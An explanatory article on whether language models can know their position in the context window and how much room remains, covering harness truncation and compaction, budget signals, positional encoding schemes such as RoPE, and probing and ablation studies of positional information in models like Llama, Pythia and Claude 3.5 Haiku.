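# Language models' awareness of their position in the context window and of the context that remains

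## What it would mean for a model to know its place in the context window

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. Its context window is the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that it can work with at once. Researchers and developers have begun to ask whether a model can tell how far into the window it is, how much of the window remains, and whether earlier text is missing. This matters because models now run for hours on long jobs, and a job that overruns the window stops or loses part of its history.

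A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a program for a user. If the agent is 150,000 tokens (pieces of text) into a 200,000-token window and the user asks how much room is left, the right answer is 50,000 tokens. The agent may well say so, but the answer alone wouldn't show whether it copied the figure from a line its software had just placed in the conversation, guessed from the look of a very long conversation, or used something inside the network that registers position.

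### Tokens, attention and the harness

A token is often a word or part of a word. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model might take in as "un", "believe" and "able". Models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so a text's token count depends on the tokenizer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the new tokenizer would turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the upper end, the agent's 150,000 tokens would become 202,500, and the conversation would no longer fit in the context window.

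To generate text, the model computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token in the context at every layer of the network. It uses the last token's activations to produce the next token, appends that token to the context, and repeats the procedure until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer or the software stops it. Tokens influence one another through attention, an operation in which each token gathers information from others and gives some more weight than others. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* puts the number of pairwise relationships at n² for n tokens. In models that write from left to right, the causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, which leaves n(n + 1)/2 pairs, or about 11 billion at 150,000 tokens. Long contexts therefore require a lot of computation. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports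 measurements of several open-source coding models on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine. For some of them, a token late in a long context took about twice as long to generate as an early one and needed more memory. Nothing in the generation procedure adds a running count of tokens to the text.

Nor does the model itself carry a memory from one call to the next. What looks like a continuous conversation is the work of the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and enforces limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It puts together instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends them to the model. If the model replies with a request to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end and sends everything again. One request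 from a user can set off hundreds of such rounds. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, write the ordinary case as

c(t+1) = c(t) ⊕ f(c(t)),

where c(t) is the context at turn t, f(c(t)) is what the model writes in response to it, and ⊕ joins the two end to end. (Tool output joins the end in the same way.)

Under this rule the agent's position can only rise, but many harnesses depart from it. Some truncate the context by removing part of it, usually the oldest, without replacing it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Context windows*, notes that chat interfaces can manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis, and an earlier edition implies that Claude models before Sonnet 3.7 silently truncated requests that exceeded the window. Other harnesses compact the context by replacing earlier parts with a summary, as Codex does automatically once the token count passes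 a threshold. A harness can also make smaller edits, such as clearing the raw output of old tool calls. Shao and colleagues go furthest by letting the model rewrite its own context as if it were a file, so that c(t+1) = f(c(t)) and no part of the old context is guaranteed to survive.

After any such removal, the agent's position falls, even though the job has continued. If the harness drops the oldest 60,000 tokens, the coding agent is 90,000 tokens in with 110,000 left, and the remaining text may not show that anything was cut. An agent that had kept a perfect count of everything it read and wrote would then overstate its position.

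### Four quantities that share a name

Someone who asks a model "how much context" may mean one of several numbers. Suppose the coding agent's window also contains a 12,000-token log file, the operator caps each answer at 8,000 tokens, and the agent has written 1,500 tokens of its current answer.

| Quantity | How to work it out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | Count the tokens from the start of the current context to the present one | 150,000 |
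| Size of a block of text | Count the tokens between the block's beginning and its end | 12,000 |
| Remaining context | Subtract the tokens already in the context from the window's limit | 50,000 |
| Remaining allowance | Subtract the tokens spent on this answer or stretch of thinking from what it may use | 6,500 |

A model that is good at one of these may not be good at another. Counting the tokens in a passage is much like counting the letters in a word, and the count is the same wherever the passage appears in the window. Even this has been hard for models. *TASE* (2025), a benchmark of such low-level operations, found that accuracy fell sharply as the text grew from a few tokens to a moderate number, although OpenAI's o3 was a marked exception. How well a model counts tokens doesn't show whether it has any representation of its own position.

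A token allowance can be entirely separate from the context window. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives the model an advisory number of tokens for everything it does in response to one user message, and a countdown of those tokens. In the guide's example, a job has a budget of 100,000 tokens and involves three calls to the model. The client resends the growing history with each call, but the budget counts each token only once, so about 81,000 tokens of it remain at the end. The conversation is then about 19,000 tokens long, which would leave about 981,000 tokens in a one-million-token window, not counting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool descriptions. Compaction widens the gap between the two figures because it frees space in the window but doesn't restore any of the budget.

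A separate cap, `max_tokens`, cuts off any response that reaches it. If the window limit is L, the response starts at position p and the cap is M, the response can be at most the smaller of L − p and M tokens long. The API for recent Claude models accepts a request even when p + M exceeds L, and generation stops if it reaches the end of the window.

None of this determines how long the answer will be. *How Much is Left?* (2026) studies the number of tokens that a model will still write before it ends its answer on its own, r = T − t, where T is the length of the finished answer and t is the number of tokens written so far. T depends on what the model goes on to write and is not set by an operator. The coding agent, with 50,000 tokens left in its window and 6,500 in its allowance, may be twenty tokens from the end of its answer. A model that can estimate T − t well has a kind of plan, but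 it can't learn anything about L from that estimate.

### Why remaining context takes two numbers

Remaining context is L − p, where the position p depends on the input and the limit L is set by the deployment. Suppose two companies serve the same model, one with a limit of 200,000 tokens and the other with a limit of 1,000,000. Both give it the same 150,000 tokens and then ask how much room is left. If the set-ups don't otherwise differ, the model performs the same computation in both and, apart from randomness in sampling, gives the same answer. The correct answers are 50,000 and 850,000 tokens, so however well the model represents its position, its answer must be wrong for at least one of the companies.

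The same model can be served with different context windows. One edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* listed a window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic later listed one million on Foundry as well, for a model of the same name. Customers also set their own limits. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* quotes one that had raised its Opus window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens. Anyone who downloads and runs a model can set the limit in a configuration. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, a manual for widely used serving software, lists the option `--max-model-len`, which caps the context to avoid memory problems.

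A model could learn a value of L in training, from documents that state the context window of a model with its name or from practice on tasks with a fixed limit. The length of its training sequences may also leave some trace. All of these fix the value before deployment, and the Foundry case shows how such a value can be right on one platform and wrong on another. Otherwise, someone has to tell the model L in the context. A wrong answer about remaining context is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know its position, since an agent that answers "850,000" when 50,000 tokens remain may have p exactly right and L wrong.

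### Where a correct answer could come from

The simplest source of this knowledge is a budget signal, text in the context that gives the number of tokens the model has used or has left. For some models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's API includes the total window size in the system prompt and adds an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic calls this feature "context awareness". A correct answer that comes from this signal shows only that the model can read the number. The number goes out of date as the model writes, so a model that produces 6,000 tokens after the last update has to account for them somehow. Opus models from 4.7 on, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several other recent models do not receive these updates, although developers can give them a task budget.

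Without a signal, a model can still make a cue-based inference, an estimate of its position from visible features of the text. A context with ninety turns, four long source files and a mass of test output is plainly long. Anyone who read the same transcript could make the same estimate and the same mistakes. really claude code's *context-awareness*, a page for an unofficial add-on to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes the usual situation as one where the user has a meter on the screen, while the model has none and mostly guesses from the length of the conversation. This is the developer's impression, given as the reason for the add-on. Such guesses are also unreliable because tokenizers differ, and a rule of thumb that suits one can be a third too low for another.

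Positional access is a stronger notion, in which the model's internal representation of position causes its report. There is some evidence that such a representation exists. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how to train models to obey length instructions, found that the length of a finished response could be recovered from activations as early as the second layer. But a model can contain information that does not affect its reports about itself. To establish positional access, an experimenter would have to show that changing the representation changes the report.

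An agent can also combine these sources. It might take L from the system prompt, recall the last update and add a rough estimate of what it has written since. Shao and colleagues define "context length awareness" as the ability to estimate how much of the budget is gone and to decide when the context needs editing. This definition covers all of these sources. It is sensible for building agents, because an agent that edits its context at the right moment is useful however it made the estimate, but it does not help to decide whether the model has any access to its own state.

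### Reports that track

A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows its place in the context window. In a 200,000-token window, a model that always output "about 50,000 tokens left" would be right only around token 150,000. It is more useful to test whether the model's reports track the real quantity, meaning that they change when it changes and other things stay fixed. A model whose estimates were always 30 per cent too low would be inaccurate but would still track its position.

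Most of the difficulty is in controlling for the "other things". The limit is easy to isolate, because an experimenter can change L without changing the text, and the argument about the two companies shows that the model's report cannot change in response. A budget signal is also easy to isolate, because an experimenter can write a false one. If a line in the context gives the remaining budget as 50,000 tokens when it is really 120,000, and the model answers 50,000, its report tracks the line. Position is harder to isolate, because nobody can add tokens to a context without adding text, and text contains cues to position. In an ordinary conversation, a model that relies on these cues will therefore also give reports that track its position, since longer contexts also look longer.

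Claims about token position particularly interest people who study self-report in language models, because humans have no token position. When a model writes that it is tired or bored, it may be imitating the many people who have written the same, and it is hard to say how the claim could be checked. Older human writing contains no first-person reports of being 150,000 tokens into a context window for a model to imitate, and such a report can be checked exactly against the token count that the API returns with every response.

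The advantage is smaller than it was. Recent training text includes developers' guides, agent transcripts and discussions of context windows. Some of these discuss "context anxiety", the developers' term for when a model hurries or gives up because it treats its tokens as nearly used up (the term doesn't imply feeling). Shao and colleagues conjecture that token counts seen in training explain why the models they tested kept returning to the same few estimates. Anthropic says it has gone further and trained its context-aware models to use the stated budget. A current model can therefore state, fluently and in the right terms, that it is running low on context when three quarters of the window is free.

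## How a transformer can come to carry absolute position

A model can have positional access only if its network represents position. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built from layers of attention. Without a mask, attention ignores word order, so designers supply position through a separate scheme. The usual scheme today encodes only the distances between tokens, not how far each token is into the window, but models still come to represent this absolute position in other ways.

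### Adding position at the input

The most direct scheme is the absolute position embedding. The model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary and another for each position, and it adds the two before the first layer. In the notation of Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, the input at position j is

h(j) = e(j) + p(j),

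where e(j) is the vector for the token and p(j) the vector for the position. The original transformer of 2017 computed p(j) from sines and cosines of j at a range of frequencies. GPT-3 learned its position vectors in training, along with the rest of its parameters.

A model with learned position vectors has information about absolute position from the first layer on. The number of vectors also sets the maximum length of its context window, because a model that learned 2,048 vectors has none for the 2,049th token. But the computation at position 1,500 uses only the vectors up to 1,500, so it would be the same if the model had twice as many.

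### Rotating queries and keys

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) acts inside attention instead. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each layer, computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values.

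RoPE rotates the queries and keys before the dot product. It takes the numbers in each vector two at a time, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point through an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. If R(m) stands for all the rotations at position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R(m)q)ᵀ(R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n−m)k.

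The last step uses the identity R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n−m), which holds because the transpose R(m)ᵀ undoes the turn R(m), leaving only the difference between the two turns. Suppose a pair turns by 0.1 radians per token. At positions 50 and 47, the query and key have turned by 5.0 and 4.7 radians. At positions 100,050 and 100,047, they have turned by 10,005.0 and 10,004.7 radians. The difference is 0.3 radians in both cases, so the score is the same.

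Adding 1,000 to every position number leaves every score unchanged, which experimenters can exploit. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) caution that hardware rounds numbers, so the scores may change in practice. RoPE also leaves the values unrotated, so their weighted average contains no direct trace of position. By design, then, the network should process a token the same way at position 50 as at position 100, except for differences in its relations to other tokens.

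That exception is large, because one of the other tokens is the first, and the distance from the first token is the absolute position. A model that encodes distances therefore needs only a recognisable first token to measure from. Zivanovic, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners*, tested this in a small RoPE network without a causal mask, built for time series and images. They gave it ten identical values, each with a random position between 0 and 50, and trained it to output the positions. With an extra learned token at the start as an anchor, the mean squared error was between 0.003 and 0.06, depending on the size of the network. Without the anchor, it was about 200 at every size. Always guessing the middle of the range would give about 208, so the networks without the anchor had learned next to nothing about position.

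*StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) explains the failure. If all the input vectors are identical, so are all the values, and any weighted average of them is that same value. Every position then has the same output, with or without a causal mask. Yin and colleagues conclude that relative schemes cannot encode absolute position adequately, and models with such schemes did badly on their tests, which required working out absolute position from uniform inputs. The conclusion is too strong for ordinary language models, because many of them place a special start token before the text, so their inputs are not all identical. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that a prompt's opening instructions could serve the same purpose.

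### What the causal mask adds

A transformer can even work without a positional scheme. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes token order matter, because the first token can attend only to itself while the thousandth can attend to a thousand tokens. Without a mask, reordering the input tokens would only reorder the outputs. Haviv and colleagues had already trained working causal language models with no positional scheme.

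Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that such a model can recover its exact position in the first layer. They chose the weights of one attention head by hand:

1. Every token's vector has a 1 in its first slot. The second slot holds 1 for the start token and 0 for all others, and the third is empty.
2. The head computes its keys from the first slot alone, so all keys are identical and a query has the same score with each of them. At position t, counting the start token as 1, the mask leaves t tokens, and softmax gives each a weight of 1/t.
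3. The head takes its values from the second slot. The start token contributes 1 × 1/t and the others contribute nothing, so the weighted average is 1/t.
4. The head writes 1/t into the third slot. The layer's feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token separately, can convert 1/t into t.

Later layers can subtract one such absolute position from another to get a relative position. The head also works in a RoPE model if its query is zero, because a rotated zero vector is still zero, so all the scores are equal.

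The signal weakens quickly as the context grows:

| Positions | Weight on the start token | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.1 and 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 100,000 and 110,000 | 0.00001 and 0.00000909 | 0.00000091 |

Each pair is 10 per cent apart, but the difference in the second pair is ten thousand times smaller. At position t, an error of ε in the stored weight shifts the recovered position by roughly t²ε. An error of one ten-millionth is therefore harmless at position 10 but shifts the result by about 1,000 tokens at position 100,000. Rounding alone also limits precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in these models, neighbouring values around 1/100,000 correspond to positions about 600 tokens apart.

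That would be enough for an agent that only needs to distinguish 100,000 tokens from 150,000. Keeping the head's weights uniform across 100,000 varied tokens would be harder. If the content of the other tokens shifts the start token's weight by 10 per cent, the estimate moves by about 10,000 tokens.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models without any positional scheme, the attention patterns most resembled those of models with a relative scheme. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tests the hypothesis more directly, using training data that favoured certain positions. Models with sinusoidal embeddings or RoPE learned the preference at both ends of the sequence, while models with only the causal mask learned it only at the beginning. A model with a general position counter should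 have learned it at any location, so the paper concludes that the mask produces a bias towards early tokens rather than a positional encoding.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove that the mask can make attention scores depend on position even in a network with no learned parameters, though in their analysis the scores tend to favour nearby tokens. This is compatible with the bias towards early tokens, which builds up over repeated rounds of attention. Both effects make the network's computation depend on position, but neither requires the network to hold a clean value of t.

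### Measurements in Llama, Qwen and Mistral

The most detailed account of how absolute position gets into trained RoPE models comes from Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They begin with a head whose scores depend only on distance, as RoPE intends. Numbering positions from 0, the weight that the token at position i gives to the token at position j is

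a(i, j) = exp(f(i−j)) / Z(i), where Z(i) = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i)).

The numerator depends only on distance, but the softmax denominator Z(i) sums one term for every token the mask allows, so it depends on the absolute position i.

How far into the text this helps depends on f. In the hand-built head of Kazemnejad and colleagues, f is constant, so Z(i) grows without limit. If a head instead favours nearby tokens, for example with exp(f(d)) equal to 0.9 to the power d, then Z is 1 at position 0, 4.1 at position 4, 9.4 at position 25 and 9.95 at position 50, and it never passes 10. Such a head's weights change markedly with position over the first few dozen tokens and hardly at all afterwards.

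Ruscio and colleagues identify a second source in the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. If earlier layers write something there that varies with position, it enters the queries and keys of later layers, and RoPE doesn't fully obscure it. The token at position 0 has a special role because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its activations at every layer depend only on that token. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, these activations were identical across eight prompts that began with the same start token, and they were about fourteen times as large as typical activations at later positions.

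Many heads give the start token a large share of their weight, a pattern known as an attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8, the sink moved with it, so the sink is anchored to that token rather than to position 0. Jerad and colleagues suggest that one reason such an anchor is useful is that its key has a fixed rotation, which a head can compare with a query's rotation to extract information about the query's position.

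To measure how much absolute position reaches the attention scores, Ruscio and colleagues fitted two regressions for each head. The baseline predicts the score between two tokens from their distance, with a separate free parameter for every distance. The full version adds the two absolute positions, i and j. Their measure of leakage is the gain in explained variance,

ΔR² = R²(full) − R²(baseline),

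so a value of 0.05 means that absolute position explains a further 5 per cent of the variation in a head's scores. They used 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long, and repeated the measurement with parts of the mechanism disabled.

| Mean ΔR² | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions, normal model | 0.0143 | 0.0153 | 0.0182 |
| All positions, no causal mask | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
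| All positions, no rotation | 0.0413 | 0.0496 | 0.0391 |
| First five positions, normal model | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| First five positions, no causal mask | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| *Share due to the mask, first five positions* | *62%* | *80%* | *49%* |
| Positions 25 to 49, normal model | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Positions 200 to 255, normal model | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Some heads leaked much more than the mean, up to 0.24 in Mistral. Switching off the rotation raised the leakage two- to threefold, so RoPE on balance hides some of the absolute position information in the residual stream. On a smaller Llama model, random tokens gave almost the same leakage as natural text. This is useful for the question of access, because random tokens have no plot or dialogue from which to infer a position.

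The effects of the mask and the residual stream are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. ΔR² is computed on the scores, which a head produces before it divides by the denominator Z(i). The denominator can therefore affect the measurement only through what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so the two sources are not separate channels. Ruscio and colleagues treat the sum of the two as an approximation. The split breaks down past the first five positions for Llama and Mistral, where removing the mask slightly raised the leakage at positions 5 to 11.

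The overall figures are also hard to reconcile with the layer-by-layer ones. Averaged across all of Mistral's heads, 12 per cent of the leakage remained without the mask, but the figures for individual layers range from about 50 to 90 per cent. An overall ratio cannot be lower than the lowest layer's ratio, so the two sets of figures must come from different ways of pooling the data.

The role of position 0 has some experimental support. With the mask off, replacing the start token's embedding in Llama with a random token's removed 40 per cent of the leakage that remained over the first five positions. But without the mask, position 0 no longer attends only to itself, so this isn't a clean test of the theory's closed loop. Attempts to find the leakage in one place failed. Deleting the single direction in the activations that best predicted position reduced it by 3 per cent. Disabling the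 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for 52 random heads. Researchers who want to change a model's represented position and see whether its answers change therefore can't count on finding a single place to intervene.

ΔR² measures how much of the variation in attention scores depends on absolute position, not how precisely someone could recover position from the network. The small values beyond the first 25 tokens therefore do not rule out an exact count, since a single direction could hold one and add almost nothing to the variance of the scores. Ruscio and colleagues also ran sixteen lengths from 56 to 768 tokens, using a few heads of Llama-3.2-1B, and found that leakage stayed level up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length. The short lengths are a more serious limit, because even 768 tokens is less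 than 1 per cent of a 100,000-token context.

### Position at 100,000 tokens

RoPE may preserve coarse information about position over much longer stretches than the 1/t head does. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculate the rotation speeds for a typical set-up modelled on Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. Even at a million tokens, the slowest pair would not have completed one turn, so its angle relative to the start token never repeats within the window. If a head used this pair to compare the current token with the start token, its score could change by about 2.4 per cent of the pair's maximum between positions 100,000 and 110,000, but by only about 0.0002 per cent over a single token. These figures describe what the rotations permit, and a trained model may not use them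 in this way.

Recent theory gives reason to doubt that transformers using RoPE can track position more finely in long contexts. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove that as the context grows, RoPE attention loses its tendency to favour near tokens over much more distant ones. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, since a key that outscores another at one position may score lower at a different one. Their proof depends only on the context's length, not its content.

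Wu and colleagues explain the trade-off behind this. The fast pairs register a shift of one token but make the ranking of two keys flip back and forth with distance, while the slow pairs keep the ranking stable but barely respond to such a shift. Under stated conditions, for a given comparison between keys, a head cannot have both stable rankings and sensitivity to neighbouring positions beyond some context length. Changing the strength of the fast pairs without retraining raised accuracy on some long-context tasks by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so existing models are not yet at the limit of what RoPE allows.

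These theorems concern how one head scores pairs of tokens. They make an exact count of position look unlikely, but they don't rule out a good estimate assembled from many heads. Jerad and colleagues found further evidence against an exact count when they trained small transformers to decide whether a string had an even number of symbols, a task where a count that is off by one gives the wrong answer. With conventional RoPE, the models failed to generalise to strings longer than those in training at all the rotation speeds tried. Models with specially built repeating rotations succeeded, but those rotations directly encode whether a position is odd or even, so the models didn't need a full count.

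In theory, then, a transformer can represent its absolute position at least roughly, even deep into a long context. The theory doesn't establish how precise that representation is at 100,000 tokens in any trained model. The constructions also only produce a number inside a vector, and a model would still have to turn that number into words to write "about 100,000 tokens". The encoder of Zivanovic and colleagues did output its positions, but only after training on 20,000 examples labeled with the correct answers. By contrast, ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token in text that seldom includes its own token count.

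## Position, progress and expected length as read from activations

A language model's activations can contain information about its position even if the model never states it. Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from the activations, without changing the language model.

### What a probe can show

To probe for position, a researcher runs the language model on many texts, saves the vector h that a chosen layer computes for each token, and pairs each vector with the token's true position t. The simplest probe is linear and predicts

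t̂ = w·h + b.

Training finds the weights w and constant b that minimise the squared error (t̂ − t)² over all the pairs. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts, because h may contain thousands of numbers and a probe with that many weights can memorise its training examples. A probe can also be a classifier, which gives a probability for each possible position, or a small neural network, which can detect relationships that a linear probe would miss.

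Two common scores for position probes are R², the share of variation explained, and the mean absolute error. Both are hard to interpret without a baseline. In texts of 1,024 tokens, random guesses would be off by about 341 positions on average, and a probe that always gave the middle position would be off by 256.

A good score on new texts shows that position can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore the part of h that the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, experimenters delete the relevant directions from the activations while the model runs (ablation), or replace the values there with values from another position, and check whether the output changes. A model may also use a quantity without being able to report it. For example, the weight an attention head gives to the opening of a text could depend on position, while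 the head's output contributes nothing to a stated estimate such as "about 900 tokens".

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, cite earlier warnings against inferring that a model uses information just because a probe can accurately read it from the activations. They add that interventions can also mislead, because they can produce illusory effects or push activations into states that never occur naturally.

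### Position in models without a positional scheme

The best-known probing result on position comes from *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022). They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, one of them without any positional scheme. That model predicted new text almost as well as a model with learned position vectors, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

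Small neural networks called probes, each trained on one layer's activations, predicted a token's position out of 1,024 possibilities. In the model without position encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. Within four layers, probes could estimate position, and by the middle of the network their mean error was about the same as for the model with learned position vectors. Position then became harder to recover in the final layers of all the models. The probes were accurate for early tokens and increasingly imprecise for later ones, as expected if the signal resembles the start token's share of attention, which shrinks as 1/t.

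Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model needs positional information. They picked a token, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, and they concluded that the model uses the positional information it acquires. But shuffling breaks up the sentences the model relies on without changing the number of preceding tokens. The result shows that the model is sensitive to word order, which it could be without using absolute position.

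### Variance or similarity

Researchers disagree about what carries the signal in such models. Both of the main proposals start from the fact that attention averages. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token so far, and suppose the tokens' vectors e(1), e(2), … have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly do. At position t the head outputs

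a(t) = (e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)) / t.

The squared length of a(t) is 1/t, so the output shrinks as the text grows. Chi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models store position this way, with the variance across the numbers in each vector falling from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* focuses instead on the directions of the vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Under the assumptions above, the similarity between the outputs at positions s and t, where s is the earlier, is √(s/t). That is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 but 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. Neighbouring tokens therefore have similar vectors, and a later layer could in principle use this similarity to reconstruct their order.

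The paper compares the two ideas in small networks, mostly with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, with inputs about 20 characters long. It scores similarity by how often the nearer of two tokens has the more similar vector, so chance is about 50 per cent. In the last layer of the trained networks, the score was between 76 and 85 per cent. Training preserved the ordering by variance much less well, and in one network's last layer the trend had reversed.

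This suggests that similarity is the better clue to position. However, networks with random, untrained weights scored higher still, at 99 per cent or more in the last layer. An untrained network hasn't learned to use position, so the pattern is a by-product of the causal mask, and finding it in a trained model isn't evidence that the model relies on it. Computing a similarity also requires more than one token's vector. One of the paper's probes receives the similarity between each token and the last token of the sequence, but the causal mask hides that last token from every earlier one.

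### The positional matrix in Pythia

Most current models do have a positional scheme. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimated how position appears in the activations of Pythia, a family of open models that use RoPE. Wang fed each model 32 sequences of 128 tokens, each made up of a start token and 127 random ones, and recorded the activations halfway through the network. If m(t) is the average vector at position t over the 32 sequences, the positional matrix has one column per position:

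π(t) = m(t) − (m(1) + m(2) + … + m(128)) / 128.

Because the tokens are random, only position varies systematically. π(t) therefore reflects a token's position rather than its content, apart from noise left over from averaging only 32 sequences.

Wang used the positional matrix to study in-context copying. Wang gave the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the repeat than the first block. In one test, Wang deleted the two directions along which the matrix varies most, at every layer.

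| Model | Copying advantage lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 32% | 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88% | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68% | 9.3 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent of the copying advantage in these models and raised the loss by at most 0.2. The two deleted directions out of the 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B therefore matter a great deal, but the last column makes it hard to tell what the model uses them for. A rise of 9.3 in the loss means the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 11,000 on a typical token. A model in that state can barely predict text, so its failure to copy doesn't show that it had been using position to copy.

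The two directions may also do little more than mark the start token. Ruscio and colleagues found that the start token's activations are much larger than those of later tokens in Llama and Mistral. If the same is true of Pythia, the start token would dominate the matrix. In GPT-2 large, where the positional matrix consists of the learned position vectors, deleting the two strongest directions removed only 2 per cent of the copying advantage and left ordinary prediction almost unchanged. The directions in which position shows up most strongly are therefore not necessarily the ones the model depends on.

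Wang had more success with a different pair of directions, the two with the most positional content relative to token content among the ten that the model's heads share most. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying advantage in six models. In GPT-2 large, the loss on ordinary text rose by only 1.3, so the damage was more selective there. These results are some evidence that copying depends on positional information, but not that the model keeps a count.

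### A count that decides where a line ends

The clearest case of a model using a count comes from text with fixed line widths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when a line should end. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 characters and leaves 8. A short word such as "tin" would fit, but the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the correct next token is a line break.

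Tokens vary in length, so the model has to add up their characters to track its position in a line. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that Haiku adapted to each width by the third line. A linear probe after an early layer recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. A set of 150 classifiers, one for each possible count, had a typical error of 5 characters.

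When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation. They therefore did not take the high R² to mean that the model stores the count along a single line. The curved shape keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the vectors for high counts very large. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They later realised that they had trained the probes on the wrong quantities, such as a blend of the current count and the line width, which shows that a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong label.

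The model compares the count with the line width through attention:

1. The token for each line break carries information about the length of the line before it.
2. Certain heads transform the current count and the line width so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. These heads then attend strongly to the earlier line break, which signals that the end of the line is near.
3. Several such heads respond at different distances from the end. Their combined output gives the number of characters remaining.
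4. Later layers compare that number with the length of the word the model is about to write and raise the probability of a line break if the word won't fit.

To test whether the count matters, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where a line break was due and changed little elsewhere. They also altered the count directly in the example about aluminium. If μ(c) is the average activation for a count of c, they replaced the activation a with

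a − μ(42) + μ(c)

and varied c. The text stayed the same, but the probability of a line break changed with the substituted count. Replacing the estimate of characters remaining had a similar effect.

Todd and colleagues found a related structure in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe at the fifth layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.86. Deleting three directions sharply increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random ones did not. They then fine-tuned the model so that its activations lay closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The three directions are evidently necessary for accurate line breaking, but sharpening them alone is not enough.

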